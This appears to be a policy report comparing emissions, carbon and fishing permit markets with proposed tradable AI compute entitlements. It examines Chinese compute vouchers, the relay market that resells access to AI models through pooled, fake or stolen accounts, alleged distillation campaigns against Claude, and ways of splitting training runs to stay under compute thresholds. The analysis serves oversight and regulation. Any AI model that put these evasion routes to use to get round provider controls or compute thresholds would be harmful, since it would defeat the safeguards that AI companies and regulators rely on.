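Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain and forms fine particles that are dangerous to breathe. In 1990 Congress created a programme for trading permits to emit it. Each permit, called an allowance, covered one ton, and the government gave most of them to the plants free. A plant that emitted less than its allowances covered could sell the rest or save them for a later year. The programme began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000 it covered about 3,200 units under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

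Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that power plants' SO2 emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions met the long-term target in 2007. But cheaper rail freight, rather than the programme, caused about a third of the early reduction by allowing plants in the Midwest and East to buy low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana.

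Compliance was nearly 100%. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute this to continuous monitoring and a fine of $2,000 for every ton a plant emitted without an allowance. According to an article in the economics magazine Choices (2005), the fine was more than ten times what it cost a plant to avoid the last ton. As recently as 2022, every facility in the programme held enough allowances, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023).

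Monitoring kept trade from doing much harm to the cap. Instruments in the chimney record a plant's emissions, and after each year ends the agency compares the total with the allowances in the plant's account. It doesn't matter whether the plant received those allowances from the government or bought them through five middlemen. A plant cheated by a dishonest seller still has to produce one valid allowance for each ton it emits.

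The agency also had few units to monitor. EPA's *Program Basics* (2024) counts 3,236 units at 1,135 power plants in 2023, and a minority of them emitted most of the sulphur. EPA's *Emission Controls and Monitoring* (2024) reports that, under a newer programme covering many of the same plants, only 16.4% of units, or about 335, had continuous sulphur dioxide monitors in 2023. These included every coal-fired unit, and their monitors measured 99% of the emissions. Plants that burn gas or oil can usually calculate their emissions from the quantity and quality of their fuel. All plants must test their equipment, and the agency audits the data.

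The Choices article describes the cost of continuous monitoring as significant and says environmental campaigners had to insist on the monitoring in 1990. It adds that the monitors also helped the market, because buyers and sellers could trust that a ton at one plant was equal to a ton at another.

### Where the pollution went

A national cap doesn't control where the pollution ends up. Before the programme started, some people feared that plants in one area would buy so many allowances that the air nearby became dangerous. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the programme produced no significant "hot spots" of this kind.

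A later study found a smaller shift. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, compared actual emissions in 2002 with a hypothetical case without trading, in which each unit emitted only what its own allocation allowed, plus any saved allowances it had used that year. They then estimated the harm from each plant's emissions with a model of air quality and mortality.

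With trade, health damage was $2.1 billion higher (in 1995 dollars), or 1.8% of the total. Sellers were more likely to be in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, while buyers were in the Midwest and East, where each ton of pollution reached more people. The 761 older coal units the study examined most closely emitted about 7 million tons, but their allowances for the year covered only 5 million. They bought allowances for two-thirds of the difference from other units.

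Trade looks better when compared with a uniform emission rate. Chan and colleagues estimate that if the government had required those 761 units to meet such a rate, with the same total emissions, health damage would have been $170 million higher and compliance would have cost $200 million more. They warn against comparing these savings with the $2.1 billion, because the figures cover different groups of plants. Trade concentrated the pollution somewhat, but not enough to undo the benefit of lower total emissions.

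The law was stricter about location. In 2005, the agency issued a tighter rule for the eastern states that still allowed trade across state lines. North Carolina and others sued, arguing that the Clean Air Act requires each state to stop its own pollution from spoiling the air in other states, and that a plant buying allowances from far away doesn't reduce the pollution it sends across the border. An appeals court struck down the rule in July 2008, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day.

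The replacement rule, issued in 2011, gave each state its own limit and greatly restricted trade between states. By the 2012 auction, an allowance under the original programme cost 56 cents. Emissions kept falling, to 852,000 tons in 2022, 93% below 1995, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024). By then, stricter rules and the decline of coal affected emissions far more than the old market did.

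Unlimited trade across states was incompatible with a legal duty that depended on where the pollution came from. Cheating wasn't the problem, since the chimney monitors worked as well in 2008 as they had before. A compute threshold is more like that duty than like the original national cap, because it also depends on where the traded quantity ends up.

### Carbon allowances: fraud that left the cap standing

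The EU's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, applies the same idea to carbon dioxide. Its market attracted far more crime than the American one. Allowances existed only as entries in national electronic registries, traders could transfer them within minutes, and some registries did little to check who opened accounts.

Between 2008 and 2010, criminals used Europe's carbon market to steal value-added tax by charging it to buyers and disappearing before paying it to the government. European governments lost more than €5 billion this way, according to the carbon market news service Carbon Pulse. Europol estimated at the time that fraud accounted for up to 90% of trading in some countries.

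Then, in early 2011, hackers stole carbon allowances worth roughly €30 million, and trading through the national registries stopped for 15 days, EUobserver reported. Czech investigators traced nearly 1.36 million stolen allowances to Britain, Estonia and Germany, according to BusinessGreen's *Czechs ask EU to stop stolen carbon credits re-entering market*.

Neither the tax fraud nor the thefts let European industry emit more. A stolen allowance still covers only one tonne when a factory hands it in, and a trader who keeps the tax collected on a sale doesn't create any new allowances. The regulator could therefore have met its environmental target even if crime in the market had been widespread.

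Carbon Pulse also listed a different kind of abuse, in which sellers put credits back on the market after a company had already used them. If a second factory could use the same credit, the two would emit two tonnes with permission for one. A total cap can hold even when there is a lot of dishonesty about who owns the permits, as long as the registry permanently cancels each permit after its first use.

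The reforms against tax fraud worked best where they removed the opportunity for it. Governments made the buyer account for the tax or exempted allowances from it, so sellers could no longer collect the tax and disappear with it. The EU also merged the national registries into a single Union Registry in 2012, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. EUobserver reported on a package of security measures that would have barred people from holding accounts if they had been convicted of money laundering, tax fraud or terrorist financing in the previous five years.

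Finding out who is behind an account proved harder. The European Court of Auditors' *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS* (2015) credits the Commission with continuous improvements but concludes that problems remained, and recommends tightening the rules for opening accounts further. *EU ETS detecting preventing and fighting money laundering in emissions trading* (2023), from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, warns that the true beneficial owner may have been concealed in about half of one group of transactions it examined, and that the real risk was probably much higher.

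A carbon regulator can tolerate uncertainty about who controls the permits because its emissions target doesn't depend on it. For a compute regulator, a hidden owner may be the whole problem, such as a broker who works through many holders' accounts.

### Fishing quotas: a total and a holding limit together

In many fisheries, the government sets the total catch of a species for the year, and each quota owner has a percentage of it. Owners may sell or lease their quota. Because trade tends to concentrate quota in a few companies, some governments also limit how much one owner may have.

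Trading quotas doesn't affect the limit on the total catch. Officials in Iceland check compliance by weighing the catch when a boat lands, so it doesn't matter who owned the quota earlier. The weakness of this method is that it misses fish that crews throw overboard.

The limits on ownership have been harder to enforce. Iceland began giving vessel owners quotas for cod and other species in 1984 and made them almost freely tradable from 1991. The ten largest companies held about a quarter of the quota in the early 1990s and about half by the late 2010s. The law bars any company or group of linked companies from holding more than 12% of the total by value, and sets separate limits for individual species.

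The effect of the 12% limit depended on which companies counted as linked. For years, the main test was whether one company owned a majority of another. Samherji, one of the largest fishing companies, owned about a third of Síldarvinnslan, another large one. Together they exceeded the limit, but the authorities counted them separately.

In late 2021, a large allocation of capelin, a small fish, took the company Brim over the 12% limit. Brim got back under it by selling quota to its largest shareholder, Útgerðarfélag Reykjavíkur, which was mostly owned by Brim's chief executive. The sale was legal because Útgerðarfélag Reykjavíkur owned less than half of Brim.

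Families posed a similar problem. In 2019, a government working group proposed counting spouses and their children as linked, which the law did not then require. That year, Iceland's National Audit Office also criticised the fisheries directorate for weak checks on which companies were connected.

When owners can transfer the use of a permit without selling it, use can be more or less concentrated than ownership. In the 1990s, some large Icelandic quota owners leased quota to smaller boats, whose skippers paid much of the catch's value in rent. A list of owners would have made fishing look more concentrated than it was. New Zealand limits how much of a species' quota one owner and any associated persons may hold, typically to 35%. But the limit doesn't apply to the tradable rights that quota produces each year, which allow the holder to catch a certain weight of fish. A company can therefore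 buy these rights and catch more than its own quota would allow.

For compute, the second kind of lease is the dangerous one, because limiting how many entitlements a broker could own would do little if the broker could rent a year's hours from everyone else. The Icelandic cases also show that such limits can fail even when nobody hides anything. The companies' ownership was public, but the legal definition was too narrow.

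These fisheries are still somewhat reassuring. A limit of 12% or 35% is meant to preserve competition and fishing towns, and it doesn't have to be exact. If a company limited to 12% ends up with 15%, the fish stock is no worse off. Fisheries regulators have had less reason to trace every indirect connection than a compute regulator would if one hidden pool of compute could produce a dangerous AI model.

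### Plan A: permits to build compute

Plan A, a detailed 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, proposes cap and trade for AI hardware. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". Governments would cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and let companies trade the permits freely. The revenue would pay for a "Citizen's Dividend".

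According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review of the scenario, the United States would have a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalent chips in 2032. The review puts the price of a robot permit at about $200,000 and the dividend at $45,000 a year. If all 80 million robots needed new permits at that price, sales would raise $16 trillion, about enough to pay the dividend to 340 million people. The scenario assumes that people will need the dividend. In a summary of an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

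Under Plan A, companies would get the permits and citizens would get a cash dividend, so brokers would have no individual shares to collect. Anyone who spent the dividend on computing would be an ordinary customer.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, by Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, describes the permits as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income that rises with the revenue. In its model, the scheme reduces income inequality but leaves ownership inequality unchanged, because the chips and robots stay with a narrow group of owners. One advantage over an ordinary tax, according to the paper, is that a company has to buy its permit before it builds anything, so it has less chance to hide the income or move it abroad later, especially if the government closely monitors the special economic zones where the machines would operate.

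The same authors are much stricter about trade when citizens own the assets. They argue that individual holdings under universal basic capital should not be transferable, because the policy would otherwise stop reducing inequality. This is consistent with allowing permit trading under Plan A, which shares out money, since everyone still gets the same dividend if one company buys another's permits. If citizens could sell their holdings under universal basic capital, ownership would become unequal again.

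Plan A's permits should still limit the total number of chips when they are traded, as sulphur allowances did for emissions, because a permit allows the same number of chips however many times it is sold. But a cap of 5 billion chips doesn't prevent one company from buying the permits for a very large share of them. The plan relies on monitoring data centres and industrial zones to find out how the chips are used, and it would also require companies to share their AI research.

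Giving the permits to citizens instead would make pooling far easier than under the entitlements considered so far. With 5 billion chips and about 340 million Americans, each person's share would be nearly 15 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 55 people could reach the EU's training threshold in a year by pooling their shares, and about 550 could reach California's. So many small groups could reach today's thresholds that regulators would have to raise them or count something else.

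According to the review, governments would probably not agree on the caps easily. A limit per person would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on the number each country already had. The review also puts the likely price of a robot permit above $200,000. These doubts about the negotiations and the economics don't affect the basic point that trading permits leaves the total number unchanged.

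### Where a meter on compute would fall short

The sulphur dioxide and fishing permit schemes both suggest that a rule is safer when officials measure the final use than when they try to police every sale. The chimney monitors and harbour scales worked however the permits had been traded, whereas the European registries and Icelandic ownership limits depended on knowing who controlled an account or company. For compute, the equivalent would be to measure training runs in the data centre, regardless of whose shares were used. Officials could then detect a large run by a broker who had bought shares from a million people as easily as one by a company that had rented the chips directly.

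But a power plant's emissions leave through a few fixed chimneys, while a training run can be spread over several sites or companies. Even if every site had an accurate meter, someone would have to know which readings to add together for each run, which again raises the question of who controls the accounts.

A unit of compute is also less uniform than a ton of sulphur dioxide, which counts the same whatever the plant was generating electricity for. Training thresholds exclude inference for users, but the same chip may train a model and serve customers on the same afternoon. A simple count of operations would put a busy chatbot service above the threshold within days, so the meter would have to distinguish training from inference.

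The sulphur programme settled its accounts after each year ended, and a plant without enough allowances had to give up extra ones later. That makes sense for pollution, because cutting a ton next year roughly makes up for an extra ton this year. A developer who has trained a dangerous model can't make up for it by using less compute next year, and the finished model can be copied. A compute meter would therefore have to alert someone during the training run.

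Small sources are the hardest case. The sulphur programme exempts generators of 25 megawatts or less, which is reasonable because combining their emissions does no extra harm. Home computers are the equivalent for compute, but their owners can in principle link them together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, far too many to recruit secretly. According to the plan, this protection would weaken if production of consumer hardware grew a great deal. A government that gave every household its own AI chips would deliberately cause that growth, and would put the chips where it had no meters.

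## What already happens to subsidised compute and AI accounts?

Two existing practices are closer to individual compute entitlements than the examples of food, company shares and fish. Chinese cities subsidise the compute that companies rent, and a large unofficial market resells access to American AI models through pools of accounts. Both show what people do with free or discounted computing, though neither gives everyone a share of it.

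### How the Chinese vouchers pay

A Chinese compute voucher works like a rebate. A company rents chips at the market price, and its city government later refunds part of the bill.

The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's guide for applicants for compute vouchers, *算力券政策申报说明*, sets four rates for computing delivered between September 2025 and March 2026.

| Applicant | Largest share of the bill refunded | Most an applicant can get |
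|---|---|---|
| Independent AI research institute | 50% | 30 million yuan |
| Company with a project in a favoured field and a computing contract of at least 20 million yuan | 20% | 5 million yuan |
| Open-source project | 20% | 1 million yuan |
| Developer of a model or agent registered since January 2026 | 10% | 300,000 yuan |

Subsidies from all levels of government combined can't exceed half the approved cost of a contract, so every recipient has to pay at least half the bill, even a company with no use for the computing. A personal entitlement would be free, so people would lose nothing by claiming one they didn't need.

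The largest refund, 30 million yuan, is a little over $4 million at about 7 yuan to the dollar, and it implies a computing bill of at least 60 million yuan. At the late-November H100 price of $2.95 an hour, a 60 million yuan bill would pay for about 330 chip-years, or two-fifths of what a run at the EU's threshold takes. This is only a rough comparison, because Chinese prices and chips are different. Three institutes with bills of that size could together reach the threshold, while a broker collecting a hundredth of a chip from each person would need 80,000 people.

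The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization announced the city's 2026 scheme in April, in *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The scheme has separate vouchers for rented compute, for using other companies' AI models and for training data. The model vouchers, which the city also calls "Token vouchers", are probably the closest thing to a token entitlement that any government offers, although they go to organisations rather than residents. The notice doesn't give the rates. As in Beijing, applicants have to show what they have already spent, and an outside auditor checks the contracts and bank records.

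### Why the supplier has to be a stranger

Both cities refund only computing from an unrelated supplier. Neither explains the rule, but it probably exists to stop related companies from inflating or inventing bills. Suppose a company rents computing worth 10 million yuan from its sister company, which bills it for 20 million. With a 50% refund, the city pays 10 million, which covers the full value of the computing. The two companies could even invent the contract, pass the money back and forth, and keep the refund. An unrelated supplier would keep the inflated payment, so the scheme would fail unless the supplier secretly returned some of it.

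Under Beijing's strict definition of "unrelated", neither party may own any part of the other, directly or indirectly. They can't share directors, supervisors or senior managers, or have an agreement to split revenue or risk, and neither may be subordinate to the other. A single share is enough to link two companies, whereas Iceland's fishing limits long linked them only through a majority stake. A ban on any ownership is also easier to apply than a test of who really controls whom, though the definition still relies on the parties to disclose their agreements. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology separately requires prices in line with the market.

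This rule covers sham purchases but not resale. A company could genuinely rent chips from an unrelated provider and then sublet them. If the bill is 10 million yuan and the city refunds half, the company pays 5 million. It could then sublet the chips for 7 million and make 2 million, while the other party would pay 3 million less than the full price.

Shanghai requires subsidy applicants to pledge that they will use everything they rent or buy for their own AI work, and to return the subsidy if a later inspection finds a violation. Compute applicants also bring their computer logs to the review. Officials can pick any job in the applicant's table and ask to see it in the log, including the type and number of chips and the start and end times to the second.

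The table also has columns for the size of each model and the number of tokens it was trained on, the two figures needed to estimate training compute. In Shanghai's invented example, a company rents 128 chips for 90 days (11,520 chip-days) and uses 10,190 chip-days. A city that collects these forms has most of what it would need for a register of subsidised training runs, though nothing in the notice suggests that it wants one.

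Logs are good evidence that the chips were used but weaker evidence of who used them, because a subtenant's training job would look much the same in the logs as the applicant's own.

### One application for many users

In Shanghai, a compute or model provider can apply on behalf of many customers at once, through a platform the city uses to coordinate computing resources. Companies based in one of the city's "AI towns" can apply through the town's operator. Convenience is a plausible reason, though the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization doesn't give one. The provider already has the contracts, bills and usage records, so small companies avoid a lot of paperwork and the city has fewer files to check.

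Beijing is trying a similar scheme for open-source projects. Developers publish their projects on one of several cloud, computing or open-source platforms, and a city agency chooses which projects to support. The platform then submits the usage records, and the subsidy goes directly to the developers.

These arrangements pool the companies' claims, but each company still rents and uses its own computing. Like an Indian ration dealer, the provider reports both how much it supplied and who received it, so a dishonest provider could claim for work that nobody did. Shanghai's platform and audits should make this harder, but the provider supplies much of the evidence. The city is evidently wary of other middlemen. It says in its notice that it has never authorised anyone to handle applications on its behalf, and asks companies to report anyone who charges them a fee in its name.

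### What officials fear, and what has happened

Wang, Zhu and Lu (2026) investigated the vouchers in *害怕被落下就盲目跟风、需求不大也要上?*, an article for Liaowang, a weekly magazine published by the state news agency Xinhua. They found that cities were using the vouchers to compete for AI companies, with very unequal budgets. One southern city capped refunds at 10 million yuan a year per company, while a provincial capital in the north-east capped them at 1 million. Some large cities in the Yangtze delta refunded 50% of a bill, and in some places a company could get more than that by combining subsidies from different levels of government.

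A manufacturing city in the Yangtze delta copied its neighbours' compute voucher scheme although its companies needed little computing, and some of the vouchers went unclaimed. Another place built a large computing centre, but local demand was less than a third of its capacity.

One official worried about arbitrage, meaning companies that come mainly for the subsidy. Such a company might open a local branch to qualify, and a city eager for investment would find it hard to judge whether the business was real. Another official complained that when subsidised AI companies collapse or disappear, they leave few assets for the government to recover.

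The first complaint is a fear about what could happen. The second seems to describe something that has happened, but the article names no company and gives no number of cases. Wang and colleagues also don't describe anyone reselling a voucher or the computing bought with one. The best-documented behaviour in the article is legal and fairly ordinary. A software company from Jiangsu province set up a joint venture in Shanghai, partly because of the city's computing subsidies.

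The unclaimed vouchers are weak evidence that resale is difficult. If subsidised chips were easy to sublet at a profit, even a company with no AI projects of its own would have a reason to claim. Rules like those in Beijing and Shanghai may discourage resale, because a company has to pay for the computing before it gets any money back, and Shanghai also requires a pledge and checks the logs. A lack of buyers may also discourage resale in a city where few people want computing.

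A free grant to individuals would be a better test, and China has made a small one. In March 2026 its national supercomputing network offered every user 10 million tokens to spend on an AI agent over two weeks, according to Wallstreetcn's *One person 10,000,000 Tokens, national supercomputing internet* (2026). After that, tokens cost as little as 0.1 yuan per million, a price at which the whole grant was worth 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents.

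No resale of these tokens seems to have been reported, and it would have made hardly any money. A broker who managed to collect the grants of a million people would have had 10 trillion tokens worth about $140,000, before paying those people. Anyone in China could buy the same tokens openly for almost nothing. Access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is expensive by comparison, and Anthropic doesn't sell it in China.

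### The market in resold AI access

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to resell their accounts. Resellers do it anyway by running relays, servers that pass buyers' requests to the AI company through the reseller's accounts and send back the answers. The AI company can see the relay but not the person using it. People in China call these services transfer stations, and researchers sometimes call them shadow APIs (an API is the channel through which one program uses another).

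*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) divides the market's participants into four groups. Merchants supply accounts and payment cards, pool operators combine hundreds of accounts into one service, relays sell that service to the public, and the customers are mostly developers and small companies. Many businesses run both a pool and a relay. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* adds professors, students and hobbyists to the customers, along with smaller resellers who buy access in bulk. Almost nobody controls the whole chain, so when an AI company closes one part of it, the suppliers and customers are still there for the next operator.

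AI access is resold fairly openly. In one ordinary office building in Beijing, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Feldman and two co-authors (2026) note in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* that such resellers advertise openly and accept the usual Chinese payment apps. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tests 20 English-language services that sell GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Every service added after the first batch had to publish its prices, accept a credit card or PayPal, and require a deposit of no more than $15.

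The best measurement of the market's size comes from the security company Team Cymru. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays across 457 networks in eight days of scanning data, and that the number later passed 80,000. A relay can serve one person or thousands, so the count is a poor guide to the number of users. In one cluster in the United States, 304 relays exchanged about 21 terabytes of data with more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong in eight days.

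Researchers are among the customers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked at papers accepted by two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. The code in 21 of these, nearly a quarter, pointed to at least one shadow API. They then traced the same services into other projects and found 17 resellers whose services appeared in 187 papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time the study ended. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where the official services aren't available, such as China.

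### What the access costs, and why it is so cheap

| Source | What is on sale | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|
| Qian | Claude tokens in China | Usually 10–30% |
| Okta, an identity-security company | Claude tokens from one English-language service | 5–15% |
| Lenhard | Tokens from the ten cheapest of 49 relays | 2–6% |

Lenhard also cites a package that cost 425 yuan for the equivalent of $3,333 in official credit, or about 0.13 yuan (roughly 2 US cents) per dollar of credit. (His article gives $0.13, which confuses yuan with dollars.) Willison (2026) points out that the investigation relied mainly on a single Chinese forum thread, so its claims about how the business works need more caution than its price list.

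These prices look very low compared with those for food benefits, which people typically sell for about half their value. But these are the prices final customers pay, and those customers may not get the model they were sold. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three resellers, and nearly 46% failed a test that identifies a model from its answers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed test doesn't prove that the reseller deliberately switched models, but someone who pays 10% of the official price for "Claude" may be getting a different model at a fairly normal price for that model.

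Resellers may have another source of income. Every request and answer passes through the relay, and Qian reports claims by Chinese developers that some operators keep them and sell them as training data. If so, those operators can afford to sell access at a loss. Qian says nobody has verified how common this is, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* warns that Qian's report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence.

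Low prices for access to AI therefore don't show that people would give up a compute share for a tenth of its value. An ordinary buyer would presumably pay much more for chip time that came from a known provider, couldn't be swapped for something worse and didn't expose private data.

### Whose accounts are they?

Resellers get their supply from free credits for new customers, discounts meant for students or companies, subscriptions their owners don't fully use, and stolen accounts or payment cards. Nobody knows how much comes from each. Qian considers the stolen share hard to verify, and Team Cymru's researchers mention promotional offers with more confidence than theft.

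The best evidence on individual sellers points to free credits. One service that Okta examined told its customers it used the $100 in credits that Amazon gives each new cloud account. Another said it relied on credits for start-ups. Both had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta found more than half a dozen advertisements for such services, which it describes as a fraction of the market. The Chinese-language services appear to be larger and more numerous, and may well use a different mix of sources.

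A reseller who charges 5–15% of the official price earns $5 to $15 from $100 of free credit. The reseller profits only if each account costs less than that to obtain, after counting the cost of accounts that the AI company closes before their credit is used up. Fake customers cost less than real ones because the reseller doesn't have to persuade them to take part or pay them every month.

Theft also happens. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 for AI use he hadn't authorised, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Kirk's team also studied data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. The data included thousands of working logins for technology and AI services, but there is no way to tell how many ended up with a relay.

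Of these sources, an unused subscription is the closest equivalent to a compute entitlement, because a real person has more than they need and somebody else uses the rest. This sharing shows that people will share an allowance even when the contract forbids it. A fake account is like an invented citizen who claims a share, and a stolen account is like a copied food-benefit card. Fake and stolen accounts could be a serious problem for an issuer, but they are not evidence of whether genuine holders would sell.

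Identity checks would help most against invented citizens. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. The relay market was still flourishing in September, when Team Cymru counted 80,000 relays, but the checks applied only to selected users, and the market might have grown more without them.

Identity checks can also lead brokers to pay real people to hold accounts instead of inventing fake holders. According to Qian, who relies here on informal conversations and desk research, agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. Worldcoin, an identity project that Altman co-founded, had a similar problem when people's iris scans sold for less than $30. If a one-off payment of $30 bought lasting control of a share worth $258 a year, such as a hundredth of an H100, a broker would recover the payment in about six weeks.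 With a thousandth, worth about $26 a year, recovering it would take more than a year.

### Accounts gathered to train rival models

Most relay customers want to write software or do other work. A few allegedly want the answers as training material for distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of another, usually more capable, model. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the leading AI companies forbid customers from using distillation to build a competitor.

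Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

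In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

These numbers are modest when divided among the accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150, or some 26 a day, which a programmer using an AI assistant could easily get through in a morning. Use varied between accounts, and Anthropic found the campaigns suspicious partly because the requests were so repetitive. But a limit on each account's use would have had to be very low to stop them.

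None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. In April the White House accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns of this kind, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls on chips, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls. Some critics found it hypocritical for a company that trains on other people's copyrighted work to complain about others training on its output. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same activity, but outsiders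 can't check most of this.

The American government has since backed the general accusation. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an advisory naming the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted.

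The number of accounts is probably a poor guide to how much of this activity was distillation. Anthropic describes one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed requests from AI companies with those of unrelated customers. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both mistook such networks for tools AI companies had built for distillation, when they mostly serve a much larger public. Team Cymru's data don't settle the question. Seventeen relays sent Anthropic 58 times as much data as they received from it, which could fit large-scale automated use, but the researchers couldn't read the messages. Ordinary coding assistants would also produce lopsided traffic, because they repeatedly send long files and earlier parts of the conversation and often get back only a few lines.

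### Buyers wanted the models, not the chips

People pool personal accounts on a large scale, and neither contracts nor current identity checks have stopped them. But they are pooling access to a finished model. A Claude or ChatGPT account doesn't let users train a large model on the AI company's chips, and nobody is known to have used pooled accounts to do so.

Even the largest alleged campaign involved very little compute. Suppose each of its 28.8 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, for about 58 billion in all, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. Anthropic doesn't publish either figure, so these are guesses. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the campaign used:

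5.8 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

One H100 does about that much in a year. If the number of tokens and the size of the model were both ten times higher, the total would be about 90 chip-years, far below the 800 needed for the EU threshold. The EU counts this compute towards the new model's total, but it would add only about 0.1% of the threshold on the first set of guesses and about 12% on the second.

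The answers are valuable because of the much larger amount of compute and research that went into the model that wrote them. This creates a different problem for compute thresholds. A company that trains on a better model's output can get more capability from each operation, so its own model may become dangerous at a total below the legal threshold. Anthropic also warns that such models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A broker who sold pooled tokens to this kind of buyer could therefore do harm without bringing a training run near a threshold. American export controls don't cover distillation on this scale either, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

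How resellers spend cloud credits also suggests that their customers want access to models rather than chip time. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credit. If a start-up could spend all of it on H100s at $2.95 an hour, it would get about 13.5 chip-years, and 60 start-ups together would have enough for a training run at the EU threshold. Yet the reseller that claimed to use start-up credits was selling cheap access to Claude and one of OpenAI's models. This is one small seller, though, and the credits' conditions might have ruled out large amounts of chip time anyway.

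Companies that need chips for training have had other ways to get them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists smuggled chips, remote access to foreign hardware and Chinese-made chips as China's ways to close the gap in computing power. It treats distillation as a separate strategy.

Existing pools are also too small for a large training run. If each of the 20,000 accounts in the network that Anthropic described had come with a hundredth of an H100, the operator would have had 200 chip-years a year, a quarter of the EU threshold and a fortieth of California's. But a market that already has 80,000 relays could conceivably produce a pool four times that size, which would reach the EU threshold.

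Demand might also change. Relays for Claude developed because people in China wanted to use it and its maker wouldn't sell it to them. The November chip rule has put Chinese companies in a similar position with rented chips in overseas data centres. These companies have far more money than the students and programmers who use relays today. If people elsewhere received transferable chip hours, those companies would have a reason to want access to the chips themselves.

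## Would cloud providers and regulators notice?

For half a century, American banks have dealt with customers who split their deposits to avoid triggering a report. The main proposal for detecting the same behaviour in cloud computing borrows heavily from the banks' rules.

### How banks add up small sums

The $10,000 threshold applies to the cash a customer pays in or takes out in a day, at casinos as well as banks. The resulting currency transaction report names the person at the counter and anyone they are acting for, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Banks and casinos send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police and prosecutors can search.

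Since 1987, banks have also had to add up related transactions. If three employees of one company each deposit $4,000 on the same day, and the bank knows that all three are acting for the company, it must treat the deposits as a single one of $12,000 and file a report. If the bank doesn't know this, it treats the deposits as separate.

Structuring is a crime even if the customer earned the money honestly, and a bank that suspects structuring must file a separate suspicious activity report. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 don't appear to have an equivalent offence. A developer that splits a training run breaks these laws only if it fails to meet the duties that apply to the run's total compute.

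Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014–2023, or some 46,000 a day, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. Most of these reports probably never helped an investigation, though an unopened report isn't quite a false alarm, because it accuses nobody and the duty to file may itself deter criminals.

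Inflation is partly to blame. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972, which was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. GAO calculates that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. A fixed compute threshold has a similar problem, because more ordinary projects will cross it as computing gets cheaper. In September 2026 the Treasury was considering whether to raise thresholds for banks and account for how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

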